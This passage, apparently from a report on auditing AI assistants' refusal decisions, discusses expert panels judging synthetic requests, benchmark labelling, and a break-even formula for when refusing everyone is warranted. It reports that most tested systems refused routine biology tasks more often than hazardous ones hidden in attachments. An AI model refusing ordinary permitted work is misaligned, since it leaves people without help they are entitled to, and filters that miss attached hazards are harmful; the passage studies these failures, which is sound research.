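Interviews would be much less useful for estimating *p* or *H*. Few criminals would agree to take part, and those who did could repeat the cover story they had given the model.

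### Expert panels on synthetic requests

A developer could also have experts judge invented requests modeled on real ones, so that no outsider reads a user's chat. The experts could then discuss the details openly, which they can't do with Clio's short descriptions.

For a biology benchmark, Marshall and colleagues had 15 specialists write prompts. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review, and the team kept only those on which the reviewers reached consensus. This gives the benchmark clear labels, but an audit of gray-zone decisions should also keep the disputed requests and record why the reviewers disagreed.

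Wintermute and colleagues' tasks show why the copies need to include attachments. One routine task is a request for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, similar to antivenom research. One of the 46 hazardous tasks is an ordinary-looking request to produce the protein described in an attached file, and the protein is a toxin. A panel that read only the messages could easily misjudge both requests. Most of the 16 systems refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones, mainly because the developers' filters blocked requests before the model could examine the files.

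A synthetic copy of a request may differ from the original in ways that affect the audit. For *PluriHarms*, a language model wrote versions of each request at several intended levels of harm, but those levels correlated with people's ratings at only 0.59. An auditor could check for this kind of problem by sending the originals and the copies to the same model. If the model refused 30% of the originals and 10% of the copies, the rewriting probably removed whatever caused many of the refusals.

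The panel would still not know who sent the original requests, so asking for a simple verdict would force each expert to guess *p*. It would be better to ask how much harm an answer could add compared with its benefit. The break-even rule then gives the malicious share above which the assistant should refuse everyone:

*B* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

An expert who thinks *H* is 19 times *B* would refuse everyone if more than 5% of the people asking meant harm. An expert who thinks *H* is 99 times *B* would refuse everyone if more than 1% did. If appeals and investigations suggested that the true share was well below 1%, both experts should favor answering. If the share might be 3%, the decision would depend on which expert was right about the harm.
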